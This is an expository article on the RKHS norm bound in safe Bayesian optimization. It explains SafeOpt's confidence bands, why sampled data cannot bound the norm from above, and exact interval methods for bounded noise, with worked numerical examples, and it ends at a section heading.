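# Estimating or avoiding the RKHS norm bound in safe learning

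## What the norm bound is and how a safety certificate uses it

Safe learning is the part of machine learning and control engineering that deals with systems that must not fail while someone is still learning how they behave. A typical task is to find a machine's best setting by trying different ones, without damaging the machine in any trial. Many safe learning methods come with mathematical guarantees, and many of these guarantees require the user to supply in advance an upper bound B on the norm of an unknown function in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The norm roughly measures how large and how rough the function is.

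In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tuned two entries of the controller that balances a Furuta pendulum, a rod hinged to the end of a motor-driven rotating arm. Each pair of values for these entries is a setting x, and f(x) is the score for running the pendulum with that setting. A score below a threshold h counts as unsafe. The function f is unknown, and each experiment gives only a noisy reading of it, y = f(x) + ε. In 30 iterations they improved the controller a good deal without running an unsafe experiment.

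To approve an untried setting, one has to rule out a sharp drop in the score between the settings already tried. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, call the task "hopeless" without some assumption about f. They assumed that f has a bounded RKHS norm and a bounded slope, and based the algorithm SafeOpt on these assumptions. Most later work on safe Bayesian optimization (searching for the best input of an unknown function while testing only inputs believed to be safe) starts from SafeOpt.

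### Kernel, space and norm

A kernel k(x, x') is a function of two inputs that sets how strongly the unknown function's values at those inputs are related. It must be symmetric, and the matrix K with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ) must be positive definite for any distinct inputs x₁, …, xₙ. For example, the kernel k(x, x') = exp(-|x - x'|) equals 1 when the inputs coincide, 0.78 when they are 0.25 apart and 0.14 when they are 2 apart.

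Adding up weighted copies of the kernel, each centred on some input, gives functions of the form g(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ). The RKHS of k consists of these sums together with their limits. Its norm, for a finite sum, is

‖g‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xⱼ, xᵢ).

The word "reproducing" refers to the property that makes the space useful: the value of f at x equals the inner product of f with the kernel centred on x, f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩. A limit on the norm therefore limits the values too. For any two inputs,

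|f(x) - f(x')| ≤ ‖f‖ · d(x, x'), where d(x, x')² = k(x, x) + k(x', x') - 2k(x, x').

The formula for finite sums is of little help with a function somebody meets in practice. As Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, point out, a general member of the space is not a finite sum of kernels, so one cannot compute its norm this way. For a few kernels there is another route. *Extensions of Positive Definite Functions* (2015) treats the exponential kernel on an interval, where that book gives the norm a boundary part as well as an integral, the boundary being just the two end points. On [-1, 1] the norm is

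‖f‖² = ½ ∫ (f(x)² + f'(x)²) dx + ½ (f(-1)² + f(1)²).

The kernel centred on 0, exp(-|x|), gives a quick check, because its squared norm must equal k(0, 0) = 1. The integral gives 1 - e⁻² and the end points give e⁻², which add up to 1.

Now take f(x) = |x|. The integral of f² is 2/3 and the integral of f'² is 2, so the first part is 4/3. The end points add 1. The squared norm is 7/3 and the norm is about 1.528. This function will serve as the running example, with nine noise-free samples spaced 0.25 apart from -1 to 1. It is unusually obliging, since anyone can write it down and integrate it. (The kink at zero does no harm with this kernel, though with a smoother kernel it could put the function outside the space altogether.)

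The f'² term makes the norm larger for rougher functions. For example, f(x) = 0.1·sin(50x) stays within 0.1 of zero, but its norm is about 3.5, more than twice that of |x|.

SafeOpt also uses a Lipschitz constant L, the largest rate at which the function's value can change per unit of distance: |f(x) - f(x')| ≤ L·|x - x'| for all pairs of inputs. For the function |x|, L is 1. The Lipschitz constant is far more familiar than the norm, and it is also more informative for a single pair of inputs. Two inputs 0.25 apart have d(x, x') ≈ 0.665, so a norm of 1.528 allows the function to change by as much as 1.02 between them, while L = 1 allows a change of at most 0.25. A norm bound is useful when combined with many samples at once.

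### The error bound without noise

Infinitely many functions pass through the nine samples. The minimum-norm interpolant s is the one with the smallest RKHS norm. It is a sum of kernels centred on the samples, with weights α = K⁻¹y, where y is the vector of sampled values, and its squared norm is yᵀK⁻¹y. For the exponential kernel and equally spaced samples this reduces to something one can do on a pocket calculator:

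‖s‖² = y₁² + Σ (yᵢ₊₁ - ρyᵢ)² / (1 - ρ²), with ρ = exp(-0.25).

For the nine samples of |x|, the result is 2.3316, just below the true 2.3333. The interpolant lies slightly below the straight lines between samples. At x = 0.875, halfway between the last two samples, it is 0.8682, about 0.007 too low.

How large could the error have been? Here the power function P(x) comes in:

P(x)² = k(x, x) - k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x),

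where k(x) without a second argument stands for the vector of kernel values between x and the samples. P is zero at every sample and grows with the distance from them. It depends on the kernel and on where the samples lie, but not on the values measured there. Halfway between two neighbouring samples of the example it is √tanh(0.125), or 0.353. The noise-free bound, as Wenzel and colleagues state it, is then

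|f(x) - s(x)| ≤ P(x) · √(‖f‖² - ‖s‖²) ≤ P(x) · √(B² - ‖s‖²) for any B ≥ ‖f‖.

This bound uses the Pythagorean theorem. The interpolant s is the orthogonal projection of f onto the span of the sampled kernels, so ‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f - s‖². The root is the part of the norm that the interpolant does not include, and P(x) converts it into the largest error it could cause at x.

With B equal to the true norm, the bound halfway between samples is 0.0146, about twice the actual error at 0.875. The bound is this tight only because B is so accurate. It rises to 0.17 with B = 1.6, which is less than 5% too high, and to 0.46 with B = 2. The samples already account for nearly all of the true norm, so when B is too high, almost everything left under the square root comes from the overestimate.

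### The band with noise

Real measurements are noisy, and for these the usual tool is Gaussian process (GP) regression. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, fixed by a mean (normally zero) and a kernel, such that the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Updating it with t noisy measurements gives a posterior mean μ_t, which serves as the prediction, and a posterior standard deviation σ_t:

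μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ y_t

σ_t(x)² = k(x, x) - k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x)

Here λ is the noise variance the user sets for the regression, and the subscript t marks quantities computed from the first t measurements. As λ shrinks to zero, μ_t becomes the minimum-norm interpolant and σ_t becomes the power function. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) show in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* that this happens because both methods project the unknown value onto the same data, in two Hilbert spaces with the same geometry. The posterior standard deviation can therefore also be interpreted without probability, as the largest possible error when the unknown function has norm 1.

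Nobody in the pendulum laboratory draws the score function at random, however. It is fixed, and only the noise is random. What a safety certificate needs is an interval around μ_t that contains this one fixed function at every input and at every step at once (a uniform error bound), except with some small probability δ over the noise. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, take such a band from a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori:

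μ_t(x) ± β_t σ_t(x), with β_t = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K_t/λ) - 2 ln δ).

(One line of their paper prints the determinant without a square root that this form requires. The algebra that follows it, and the derivation by Tokmak and colleagues, have it right.)

| Symbol | Meaning | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| μ_t, σ_t, K_t | prediction, its standard deviation, kernel matrix of the tested inputs | computed from the data |
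| δ | permitted probability that the band fails | the user's choice |
| λ | noise variance entered into the regression | the user's choice |
| k | kernel whose RKHS has to contain f | assumed |
| R | how strongly the noise can scatter (for noise that stays within ±b, R = b will do) | assumed, often from knowledge of the sensor |
| B | upper bound on ‖f‖ | assumed |

The assumption about R is seldom a concern, and Fiedler and colleagues call it harmless in many cases and easy to interpret. The assumption about B is more of a concern, and B makes up most of β_t. Suppose the nine samples of |x| come with a little noise, R = 0.01, and the user sets λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. The second term of β_t is then 0.66, and B contributes 1.53 if set to its true value. Halfway between samples σ_t is about 0.36, so the band extends 0.79 to either side of the prediction, compared with 0.0146 in the noise-free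 case. Little of this difference comes from the noise itself. It arises mainly because the noisy band multiplies σ_t by all of B, whereas the noise-free bound first subtracts what the samples already account for.

### One step of SafeOpt

SafeOpt starts from a set S₀ of inputs that somebody already knows to be safe; the controller now in use would be one. At each step it computes the band, intersects it with the bands of earlier steps so that the interval at any input can only shrink, and calls the lower end ℓ_t(x) and the upper end u_t(x). It then enlarges the safe set. An input x' enters if some x in the previous safe set satisfies

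ℓ_t(x) - L·|x - x'| ≥ h.

Even if f(x) is at the bottom of the band and f falls at the maximum rate L from x to x', f(x') is still above the threshold.

SafeOpt considers two kinds of candidate within the enlarged set. Potential maximizers are inputs whose upper end u_t(x) is at least as high as the highest lower end in the set, so they might still be the best. Potential expanders are inputs where a favourable measurement could bring new inputs into the set, that is, where u_t(x) - L·|x - x'| ≥ h for some x' outside it. SafeOpt next tests the candidate with the widest interval.

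In the running example, suppose the nine sample positions are the only available inputs, h = 0.2, L = 1, and the search begins at x = 1 with noise-free measurements, so that the noise-free bound can supply the intervals. The first test returns f(1) = 1. Since 1 - |1 - x'| ≥ 0.2 for every x' from 0.2 upwards, the inputs 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 join the safe set. The widest interval is at 0.25, running from -0.55 to 1.49, and 0.25 is both a potential maximizer and a potential expander. SafeOpt tests it and gets 0.25. This extends the certificate only 0.05 further, which is not enough to reach x = 0, where f(0) = 0 is unsafe, so the safe set stops growing. The inputs from -1 to -0.25 are as safe as their mirror images, but SafeOpt never reaches them because they lie on the far side of the unsafe dip. The theorem of Sui and colleagues allows for this, since it guarantees that, with probability at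 least 1 - δ, every test is safe and, after enough steps, the algorithm finds an input close to the best one it can safely reach.

B had little effect in that step, because the measurement at x = 1 was exact and the rest of the step relied on L. When measurements are noisy, the lower end ℓ_t(x) contains the term -Bσ_t(x) at every input, including those already tested, so B directly determines how far the safe set extends.

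The first version of the theorem used a cruder band, with a half-width of √β_t standard deviations and β_t = 2B + 300γ_t log³(t/δ). (In that paper, B bounds the squared norm, and γ_t measures how much information t samples can give about the function.) At the tenth step with δ = 0.01, √β_t exceeds 300 even if γ_t is only 1. Intervals that wide are useless in experiments, so people who implemented SafeOpt used a constant instead. Fiedler and colleagues list papers that use 2, 3 or 4, and they know of no earlier implementation that used a valid band.

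### What a wrong bound does

Keep only the two outer samples of |x|, at -1 and 1. The minimum-norm interpolant through them has the value 0.648 at x = 0, and the power function there is 0.873. With the true norm, the bound allows an error of 0.660. The lower end of the interval is -0.012, and the true value, 0, lies barely inside. Now let the user assume B = 1.4, which is 8% too low. The permitted error shrinks to 0.389 and the lower end rises to 0.259. Sui and colleagues mention a variant of SafeOpt that certifies an input whenever this lower end is above the threshold, and with h = 0.2 that variant would certify x = 0. The two samples give no warning, since their interpolant has a norm of only 1.327, which agrees perfectly well with B = 1.4. (Nor can samples alone supply a valid B.)

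Fiedler and colleagues measured how often this kind of mistake leads to an unsafe test. They generated random functions with an RKHS norm of exactly 10 and set the safety threshold a little below each function's average. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function with fresh noise, permitting a failure rate of 1%. On one of the functions, no run violated the safety threshold when SafeOpt used the true norm, but 1,338 runs did with an assumed norm of 2.5, and 2,862 did with the popular constant β = 2 in place of the computed β_t.

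That function was the worst of a hundred, and the averages look much milder:

| Setting (true norm 10) | Runs that never start | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

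Final performance is how far the score exceeds the threshold at the input the model finally rates best, as a share of the maximum possible. With a bound four times too small, the average of 0.859% is still under the permitted 1%. But the theorem's guarantee applies to each fixed function separately, and an engineer has only one machine. If that machine resembles the worst function, more than one run in eight is unsafe. These functions are synthetic and one-dimensional, so the percentages should not be applied to a real controller, but they do show that the guarantee can fail in experiments when the bound is too small.

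The table also shows how conservative the method is. Even with the exact norm, three in ten runs never got started, and with a bound twice as large, two in three never did. The zeros in the B = 10 row also suggest this, because a valid band could have failed in 100 of 10,000 runs and still met its guarantee. The method therefore has slack even before anyone adds a margin.

Tokmak and colleagues give a more extreme case. In their introductory example they assumed a norm five times the true one, and the algorithm could not test anything because no input was safe with the required probability. The same happens in the running example. Suppose a single noisy reading of |x| at x = 1 is exactly 1, with the same R, λ and δ as before. With the true norm, the lower end of the band at that input is 0.80, above h = 0.2. With five times the true norm it is 0.193, so the input just tested no longer passes.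 The original SafeOpt keeps its starting inputs in the safe set by definition, so its search would only stall. In another of their examples, on a function of norm 5, SafeOpt with B = 25 stayed safe but failed to find the optimum in the iterations it had, while with B = 1 it tested unsafe inputs.

Guessing high is therefore a poor substitute for knowing the norm, and Fiedler and colleagues add that it is unclear what would count as a high guess. Knowing the range of the scores is not enough to tell. The ripple of height 0.1 had a norm of 3.5, but a ripple of the same height that oscillates ten times as fast has a norm of about 35.

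## Why samples alone never bound the norm from above

Samples give only a lower bound on the function's norm. The norm of the minimum-norm interpolant s can be computed from the measurements, but it never exceeds the true norm. The proof is short, and people who disagree on other questions about B accept the result.

### The lower bound

As in the noise-free error bound, ‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖f - s‖², so ‖s‖ ≤ ‖f‖. This equality holds because f - s is zero at every sample xᵢ. By the reproducing property, ⟨f - s, k(·, xᵢ)⟩ = 0, so f - s is orthogonal to s, which is a weighted sum of the kernels k(·, xᵢ).

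*Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) uses the same argument to show that s is the minimum-norm interpolant, since f can be any other function in the space that passes through the data. The proof assumes nothing else about f.

A further sample at x changes the lower bound in a simple way. Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, derive

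‖s₊‖² = ‖s‖² + (f(x) - s(x))² / P(x)²,

where s₊ is the interpolant after the new sample. The lower bound never falls, and it rises only when the new value differs from the prediction. With only the two outer samples of |x| it was 1.327. A third sample, at the midpoint, lifts it to 1.521, because the true value there is far below the prediction. Five equally spaced samples give 1.525 and nine give 1.527, almost the true norm.

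*Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues, 2021) shows a similar curve for a function built from 25 bell-shaped kernels. After about 40 random samples, the lower bound had essentially reached the true norm, and samples at a well-chosen set of peaks and valleys would have been enough to reach over 90% of it. A curve that has levelled off has not necessarily reached the true norm. It had in both examples, but we know that only because the true norm was available for comparison.

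### A function that vanishes at every sample

Choose any input x* that is not among the samples, take the kernel centred on it, and subtract that kernel's own minimum-norm interpolant:

g = k(·, x*) - Σ wᵢ k(·, xᵢ), with w = K⁻¹ k(x*).

By construction g is zero at every sample. At x* itself its value is k(x*, x*) - k(x*)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x*), which is P(x*)². Its norm follows from the reproducing property again:

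‖g‖² = ⟨g, k(·, x*)⟩ - Σ wᵢ ⟨g, k(·, xᵢ)⟩ = g(x*) - Σ wᵢ g(xᵢ) = P(x*)².

So ‖g‖ = P(x*). For any number c, the function s + c·g passes through all the data, because g is zero at every sample point. Since g is orthogonal to s, the squared norm of s + c·g is ‖s‖² + c²P(x*)². The data don't limit c, so they can't bound the norm from above.

In the running example, with x* = 0.625, g is a nearly triangular bump 0.124 high that fills the gap between 0.5 and 0.75 and is zero everywhere else. Adding cg with c ≈ 4 lifts the interpolant by 0.5 at x* and gives a function with norm 2.08. Lifting it by 5 gives a norm of 14.3, and lifting it by 50 gives 142. All these functions agree exactly on the nine samples. Scharnhorst and colleagues state the general result that, for any proposed limit on the value at an untested input, some function in the space fits the data and exceeds that limit, however many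 samples there are.

As samples get closer together, a bump hidden between them requires a larger norm. If the samples were 0.001 apart, a bump of 0.5 between two of them would require a norm of at least 22. A user who already has a norm bound of 2 could therefore rule out such a bump. Without a bound, the user would know only that the function either has no such bump or has a norm of at least 22.

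The same g settles how good the noise-free error bound is. Suppose B really is an upper bound, and choose c as large as B allows, which is √(B² - ‖s‖²) / P(x*). The function s + c·g then differs from s at x* by

c · P(x*)² = P(x*) · √(B² - ‖s‖²),

which is precisely the error bound. With -c in place of c, one reaches the lower end of the interval. Both ends therefore belong to functions that fit the data and respect B, and no cleverer analysis could narrow the interval at x* without a further assumption. (Divided by its own norm, g is also the function behind the worst-case reading of the posterior standard deviation that Kanagawa and colleagues give.) Anyone who wants a narrower noise-free interval from the same samples has to find a smaller valid B or assume something else about f.

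### A tent between two samples

Adding a triangular spike to |x| shows the same thing without any kernel algebra. The spike has height 0.5 and half-width 0.1 and is centred at 0.625. It runs from 0.525 to 0.725, between the samples at 0.5 and 0.75, so all nine measurements stay the same. The integral formula for the exponential kernel gives an increase of 2.54 in the squared norm, nearly all of it from the spike's two slopes of ±5, which raises the norm from 1.53 to 2.21. The function's steepest slope rises from 1 to 6.

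Subtracting the tent instead lowers the score at 0.625 to 0.125, below the threshold h = 0.2. A user with the same nine samples and an assumed B of 1.6 would compute an interval from 0.45 to 0.79 at that input and approve it, even though it is unsafe. The interval is guaranteed to contain the true score only if the function's norm is at most B. This function's norm is 2.19, so the assumption was false, and the user could not have detected that from the samples.

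The tent also shows that samples cannot bound the Lipschitz constant L from above. The slope of the steepest line between two samples is a lower bound on L, just as ‖s‖ is a lower bound on the norm, and that slope is 1 with or without the tent. Scharnhorst and colleagues remark that assuming some Lipschitz constant exists, without a limit on its size, is vacuous. Replacing B with L may still be sensible, but only if engineers know more about slopes from other sources.

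A common practice is to multiply the lower bound by a safety factor. Scharnhorst and colleagues do this, recommend using expert knowledge to set the factor, and say that it carries no hard guarantee. For the tent above, a factor of 1.45 would have been enough. For a tent of the same height and a tenth of the width, the norm is 5.23 and the factor would have to be 3.4. Since the tent can always be made narrower, no fixed factor is enough for every case.

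### Refuting a bound without confirming it

Samples can still rule out a bound B that is too small, because if ‖s‖ > B, then ‖f‖ > B as well. For |x|, a proposed bound of B = 1.5 is consistent with the first two samples, which give ‖s‖ = 1.327, but the third raises ‖s‖ to 1.521 and rules it out.

The opposite result, ‖s‖ ≤ B, only means that no contradiction has turned up yet. Take the function with the tent added and B = 1.6. The nine samples are consistent with this bound. A tenth sample at 0.625 returns 1.125 where the interpolant predicts 0.620, and the lower bound jumps from 1.53 to 2.09. That disposes of 1.6. It does not dispose of 2.1, which is also too small. (Whether a method could nevertheless adapt its intervals to an unknown norm is a separate matter, on which statisticians have proved theorems about adaptive confidence intervals.)

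Noise makes it difficult even to refute a bound, because an interpolant of noisy readings also fits the noise, which increases its norm. Suppose that each of the nine readings of |x| can be off by up to 0.05, and that the errors happen to alternate between +0.05 and -0.05. The interpolant then has a norm of 1.61, so a user who compared it with B = 1.6 would reject a valid bound. Denser sampling makes the problem worse. With 2,001 readings spaced 0.001 apart and random errors of at most 0.01, the interpolant's norm is typically about 8.3, more than five times the true norm.

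A sound test has to allow for noise. If the noise is at most b in magnitude, the test minimizes cᵀK⁻¹c over all vectors c of possible true values, which are those with |cᵢ - yᵢ| ≤ b. The actual values f(xᵢ) satisfy this constraint, so the square root of the minimum is a valid lower bound on ‖f‖. Scharnhorst and colleagues use the function that attains this minimum as a central prediction. Maddalena and colleagues get the same number by computing how much the noise can have inflated the squared norm.

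Allowing for measurement error weakens the lower bound that samples place on the norm. Suppose the nine readings happen to be exact, but the user knows only that each is within 0.05 of the true value. The smallest compatible norm is then 1.42, so the user cannot rule out B = 1.5, even though three samples known to be exact would rule it out.

Noise weakens the error band in the same way. *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2024) multiplies the posterior standard deviation by √(B² - c*), where c* is a minimum of this kind with (K + λI)⁻¹ in place of K⁻¹. The more of the data noise could explain, the smaller c* is and the wider the band. All of this assumes a hard limit on the noise. Without one, an improbable run of errors could account for any data, so a refutation holds only with some probability.

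### What the formulas for the norm require

Theory might provide the upper bound that samples cannot. Mathematicians have studied the RKHS norm for decades and can write it in many ways. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed these representations to see whether any could be used to calculate B from realistic prior knowledge.

Some characterizations of the RKHS norm hold for any kernel and define the norm through an optimization over finite sets of inputs. In one, the norm of f is the largest lower bound ‖s‖ that any finite set of samples could produce. In another, it is the smallest B for which the matrix B²K - yyᵀ has no negative eigenvalue for any finite set of inputs, where K is the kernel matrix and y is the vector of exact function values at those inputs. For a given set of samples, the matrix condition holds exactly when ‖s‖ ≤ B, so it is equivalent to the refutation test. Getting an upper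 bound from either characterization would require knowing the exact value of f at every possible input. Fiedler and colleagues add that nobody knows how to connect these optimization problems with the properties of a function that an engineer might be sure of.

For a continuous kernel on a bounded, closed domain there is also a series, due to Mercer. It splits f into basis functions φᵢ, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ that the kernel determines, and

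‖f‖² = Σ ⟨f, φᵢ⟩² / λᵢ,

where ⟨f, φᵢ⟩ is here the ordinary integral of the product. The eigenvalues shrink towards zero, so the division magnifies whatever f contains in the far terms. Kanagawa and colleagues work out a family of periodic kernels on [0, 1] whose basis functions are sines and cosines, and in which an order s (a whole number here, not the interpolant) sets the smoothness. In that family a coefficient at frequency j counts j^(2s) times in the squared norm. Take a ripple with 100 oscillations and a height of 0.014, so a coefficient of 0.01. It adds 1 to the squared norm if the order is 1, and 10,000 if the order is 2. Knowing the first 99 frequencies perfectly would not help a user who has missed this ripple. What one needs is a guarantee about all the remaining coefficients together, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no practically relevant case in which anyone has obtained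 B this way.

If the kernel depends only on the difference x - x', an integral over all frequencies takes the place of the series:

‖f‖² = (1/2π) ∫ |f̂(ω)|² / k̂(ω) dω,

with f̂ and k̂ the Fourier transforms of the function and the kernel. This formula applies to functions on the whole line. A machine's settings lie in a limited range, and *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2017) quotes the rule for that case: the norm on the range is the smallest norm among all extensions of f beyond it. For the exponential kernel, the cheapest extension of |x| decays exponentially on either side of [-1, 1]. It contributes ½f(-1)² on the left and ½f(1)² on the right, and this is where the boundary part of the norm formula comes from.

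In principle the rule helps, because any extension yields an upper bound. But the user still needs the extension's whole spectrum, and the requirements at high frequencies can be extreme. With the popular Gaussian kernel exp(-(x - x')²/2), a component at ω = 10 counts about 5·10²¹ times as much as one near zero.

Sobolev norms come closest to something an engineer could recognize, because they are built from integrals of squared derivatives. *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* (2018) uses the fact that the RKHS norm of the exponential kernel is exactly of this type in odd dimensions. In one dimension the norm involves only f and f', so limits on magnitude and slope would bound it. In three dimensions it involves second derivatives, and in five dimensions third derivatives. For many other kernels, the RKHS and Sobolev norms agree only up to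 constant factors, so a user would also need numerical values for those constants.

The formulas work well enough when someone can write the function down. Wenzel and colleagues list exact norms for simple functions on [-1, 1] under three kernels of increasing smoothness, starting with the exponential kernel. For sin(2πx), the norms are 4.50, 21.2 and 64.7. For exp(-0.5x), they are 1.74, 1.85 and 1.39. For |x|, the norms under the two smoother kernels are infinite. Even a user with a good sense of the function's shape would need a new sense of its norm for each kernel.

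### A bound from magnitude alone?

One published formula promises to do better. *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2022) proposes that

‖f‖ ≤ sup |f(x)| / inf √k(x, x'),

where both extremes range over the domain. This would be very convenient, because engineers often do know the range of a quantity. Reed and colleagues also tell their readers that B "can be formally bounded" by a technique of Jackson and colleagues, apparently this one.

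As stated, the formula is false. On [-1, 1] the exponential kernel is never smaller than e⁻², so the formula implies that no function with maximum absolute value 1 has a norm above e ≈ 2.72. But the true norm of sin(2πx) is 4.50. For 0.1·sin(50x), the formula gives a bound of 0.27, while the true norm is about 3.5.

No repair is possible for other kernels either, as g shows. Let x* be the point where the power function P is largest. Since g is zero at the samples, |g(x)| ≤ P(x)·‖g‖ ≤ P(x*)², so |g| is largest at x*. Dividing g by P(x*)² gives a function with height 1 and norm 1/P(x*). With the nine samples, this norm is 2.84, already above 2.72. As the grid gets finer, P shrinks to zero for any continuous kernel on an interval, so the norm grows without limit while the height stays at 1. An upper bound on the norm therefore requires some knowledge of how rough the function can be.

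Fiedler and colleagues conclude that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody can currently derive a concrete number for B from realistic assumptions except in trivial cases. This conclusion describes the literature and does not prove that a derivation is impossible. The one-dimensional exponential kernel shows that it also depends on what counts as trivial and realistic. Fiedler and colleagues also suggest that the gap attracted little attention because most other uses of kernels don't require the norm. For example, proofs of how fast a support vector machine (a standard kernel-based classifier) learns only need the target to lie in or near the space, and the algorithm doesn't use the norm. SafeOpt needs a value for B before the first experiment, because when every failure is harmful there can be no trial phase for tuning it.

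## Keeping the bound as an assumption and computing exactly what follows

Samples alone cannot bound the RKHS norm from above, so any guarantee about an untested setting must start from something the user assumes. Several researchers therefore keep the norm bound B as an explicit assumption and try to compute exactly what B and the data imply about the function, without adding extra conservatism.

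Much of the caution in existing methods comes from sources other than B, which is a good argument for this approach. SafeOpt was overcautious in the earlier experiments even with the exact norm, and it is overcautious in the running example too. Suppose each of the nine readings of |x| is within 0.01 of the true value, and the user knows the true norm. SafeOpt's band then extends 0.79 to either side of the prediction at a point halfway between samples. A formula designed for noise with a hard limit gives 0.10 from the same samples and the same B, and a user who has justified B should get this narrower band.

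An exact calculation also makes a failed certificate easier to interpret. If the data and assumptions allow no narrower interval, the user knows that only more data or better assumptions will help.

### A closed formula for bounded noise

Maddalena and colleagues assume that f has a norm of at most B and that each reading is off by at most b. They assume nothing about the distribution of the errors or their independence, so the result also holds for a sensor that always reads a little too high. For a prediction ŝ, their bound can be written as

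|f(x) - ŝ(x)| ≤ P(x)·√(B² - m²) + b·Σ|wᵢ(x)| + |s̃(x) - ŝ(x)|.

Here s̃ is the minimum-norm interpolant of the noisy readings, w(x) = K⁻¹k(x) is the vector of weights on those readings in s̃(x), and m is the smallest norm among functions that pass within b of every reading.

The term with the root is the noise-free bound with m in place of ‖s‖, because the user no longer knows f's exact values at the samples. The term with the weights is the most the noise can have moved the interpolant at x. The last term is the gap between that interpolant and the prediction the user wants, which normally smooths out the noise instead of passing through every reading.

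Maddalena and colleagues prove the bound for two choices of ŝ: kernel ridge regression, which gives the same prediction as the Gaussian process posterior mean, and a form of support vector regression, which uses the function of norm m itself. Finding m takes one small optimization for the whole data set. They suggest that a user can skip it by replacing the root with B, and report that this loosened the bound only slightly in their experiments. In the running example with b = 0.01, however, it would raise the error bound from 0.10 to 0.55, because the samples already account for nearly all of the true norm.

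The term with the weights can become large near the edges of the domain. With the exponential kernel, the weights halfway between two samples add up to 0.99, so this term never exceeds b there. Smoother kernels can put large weights of alternating sign on the samples near an edge, and an extra sample may then widen the interval. When Maddalena and colleagues increased the number of samples from 20 to 100 in a one-dimensional test, the average width of the interval fell from 1.20 to 0.73 for one of their predictions and from 1.35 to 0.74 for the other, but both intervals widened at the ends of the domain. Intersecting the new interval with the old one prevents this widening, and the result is still valid because both contain f.

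They also tried a two-dimensional function, one coordinate of the chaotic Tinkerbell map, with 625 readings and noise of up to 0.5. The average error bound was 2.10 with samples on a grid and 3.60 with random samples. Adding 44 samples along the boundary to the random ones reduced it to 2.66. They had a formula for the function, so they could choose B by evaluating the function without noise, computing the norm of the interpolant and applying a safety factor, which gave 196.1.

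Reed and colleagues point out that the gap term generally makes this bound wider than their own bound for Gaussian process regression. But neither formula gives the tightest possible bound.

### The tightest interval as a convex program

The closed formula considers the worst errors twice. The root assumes the errors that leave the most norm unexplained, and the weight term assumes the errors that shift the interpolant the furthest. No single set of errors need do both. Scharnhorst and colleagues avoid this by asking directly how high f(x) could be, given everything the user knows:

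maximize f(x) over all functions f with ‖f‖ ≤ B and |f(xᵢ) - yᵢ| ≤ b for every sample.

This is a search over infinitely many functions, but only n + 1 numbers matter, namely the values at the n samples and at x. Any function in the space splits into a weighted sum of the kernels centred on those n + 1 inputs and a remainder orthogonal to them. The remainder is zero at all these inputs, so it uses up norm without changing any value of interest, and the best function has none. The search is therefore the same as the program

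maximize cₓ over c₁, …, cₙ and cₓ

subject to

(c, cₓ)ᵀ K₊⁻¹ (c, cₓ) ≤ B²

|cᵢ - yᵢ| ≤ b for i = 1, …, n,

where K₊ is the kernel matrix of the samples together with x.

The variables cᵢ are candidates for the true values at the samples, and cₓ is the candidate for f(x). The quadratic constraint requires the smoothest function through all these values to have a norm of at most B. Without it, cₓ could be arbitrarily large. The other constraints bring in the data by keeping each cᵢ within b of its reading. The program is convex, so standard solvers find its global maximum. Minimizing cₓ instead gives the lower end of the interval. If no values satisfy all the constraints, B or b must be too small.

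Each end of the interval is the value at x of some function that meets every assumption, so no method using the same B, b and data can give a narrower interval guaranteed to contain f(x).

In the running example, let B = 2 and suppose the nine readings are exact, though the user knows only that each is within 0.05 of the true value. At x = 0.875, the closed formula centred on the interpolant gives an interval from 0.32 to 1.41, and the convex program gives 0.32 to 1.38. The lower ends agree because the errors that lower the neighbouring readings the most are here also the ones that leave the most norm unexplained, so considering the errors twice does not loosen the lower bound. With nine samples and little noise, the program is hardly worth the extra effort, and at this input it does not improve a certificate that needs only the lower end.

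The gain was much larger in the examples of Scharnhorst and colleagues. One example is a chemical reactor with limits on two concentrations. To check whether a planned sequence of inputs would keep the reactor within its limits, they computed a box at each time step that was guaranteed to contain both concentrations. The boxes had an average area of 0.178 with the closed formula and 0.074 with the program. One planned sequence could be certified with the program but not with the closed formula, which gave a box that extended below a concentration limit.

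In another example, the task was to minimize a known cost while keeping an unknown function below a limit. The best possible cost was 5.69. Replacing the unknown function with the upper end of the interval gave a cost of 13.21 with 64 random samples and 7.67 with 100 samples on a grid. The excess over 5.69 comes from guaranteeing the limit under the stated assumptions, and better placed samples reduce it considerably.

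New data can widen the closed formula's interval but never the program's. Repeated readings at one input can also narrow it. If one reading is too high by exactly b and another is too low by exactly b, only one value is compatible with both, so the user knows f there exactly.

The drawback is computing time, since every new x requires two optimizations whose size grows with the number of samples. Scharnhorst and colleagues therefore derive the dual program, a minimization in which every feasible point gives a valid upper limit on f(x). A user can stop the solver early and get an interval that is wider than necessary but still valid.

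### Noise with limited energy

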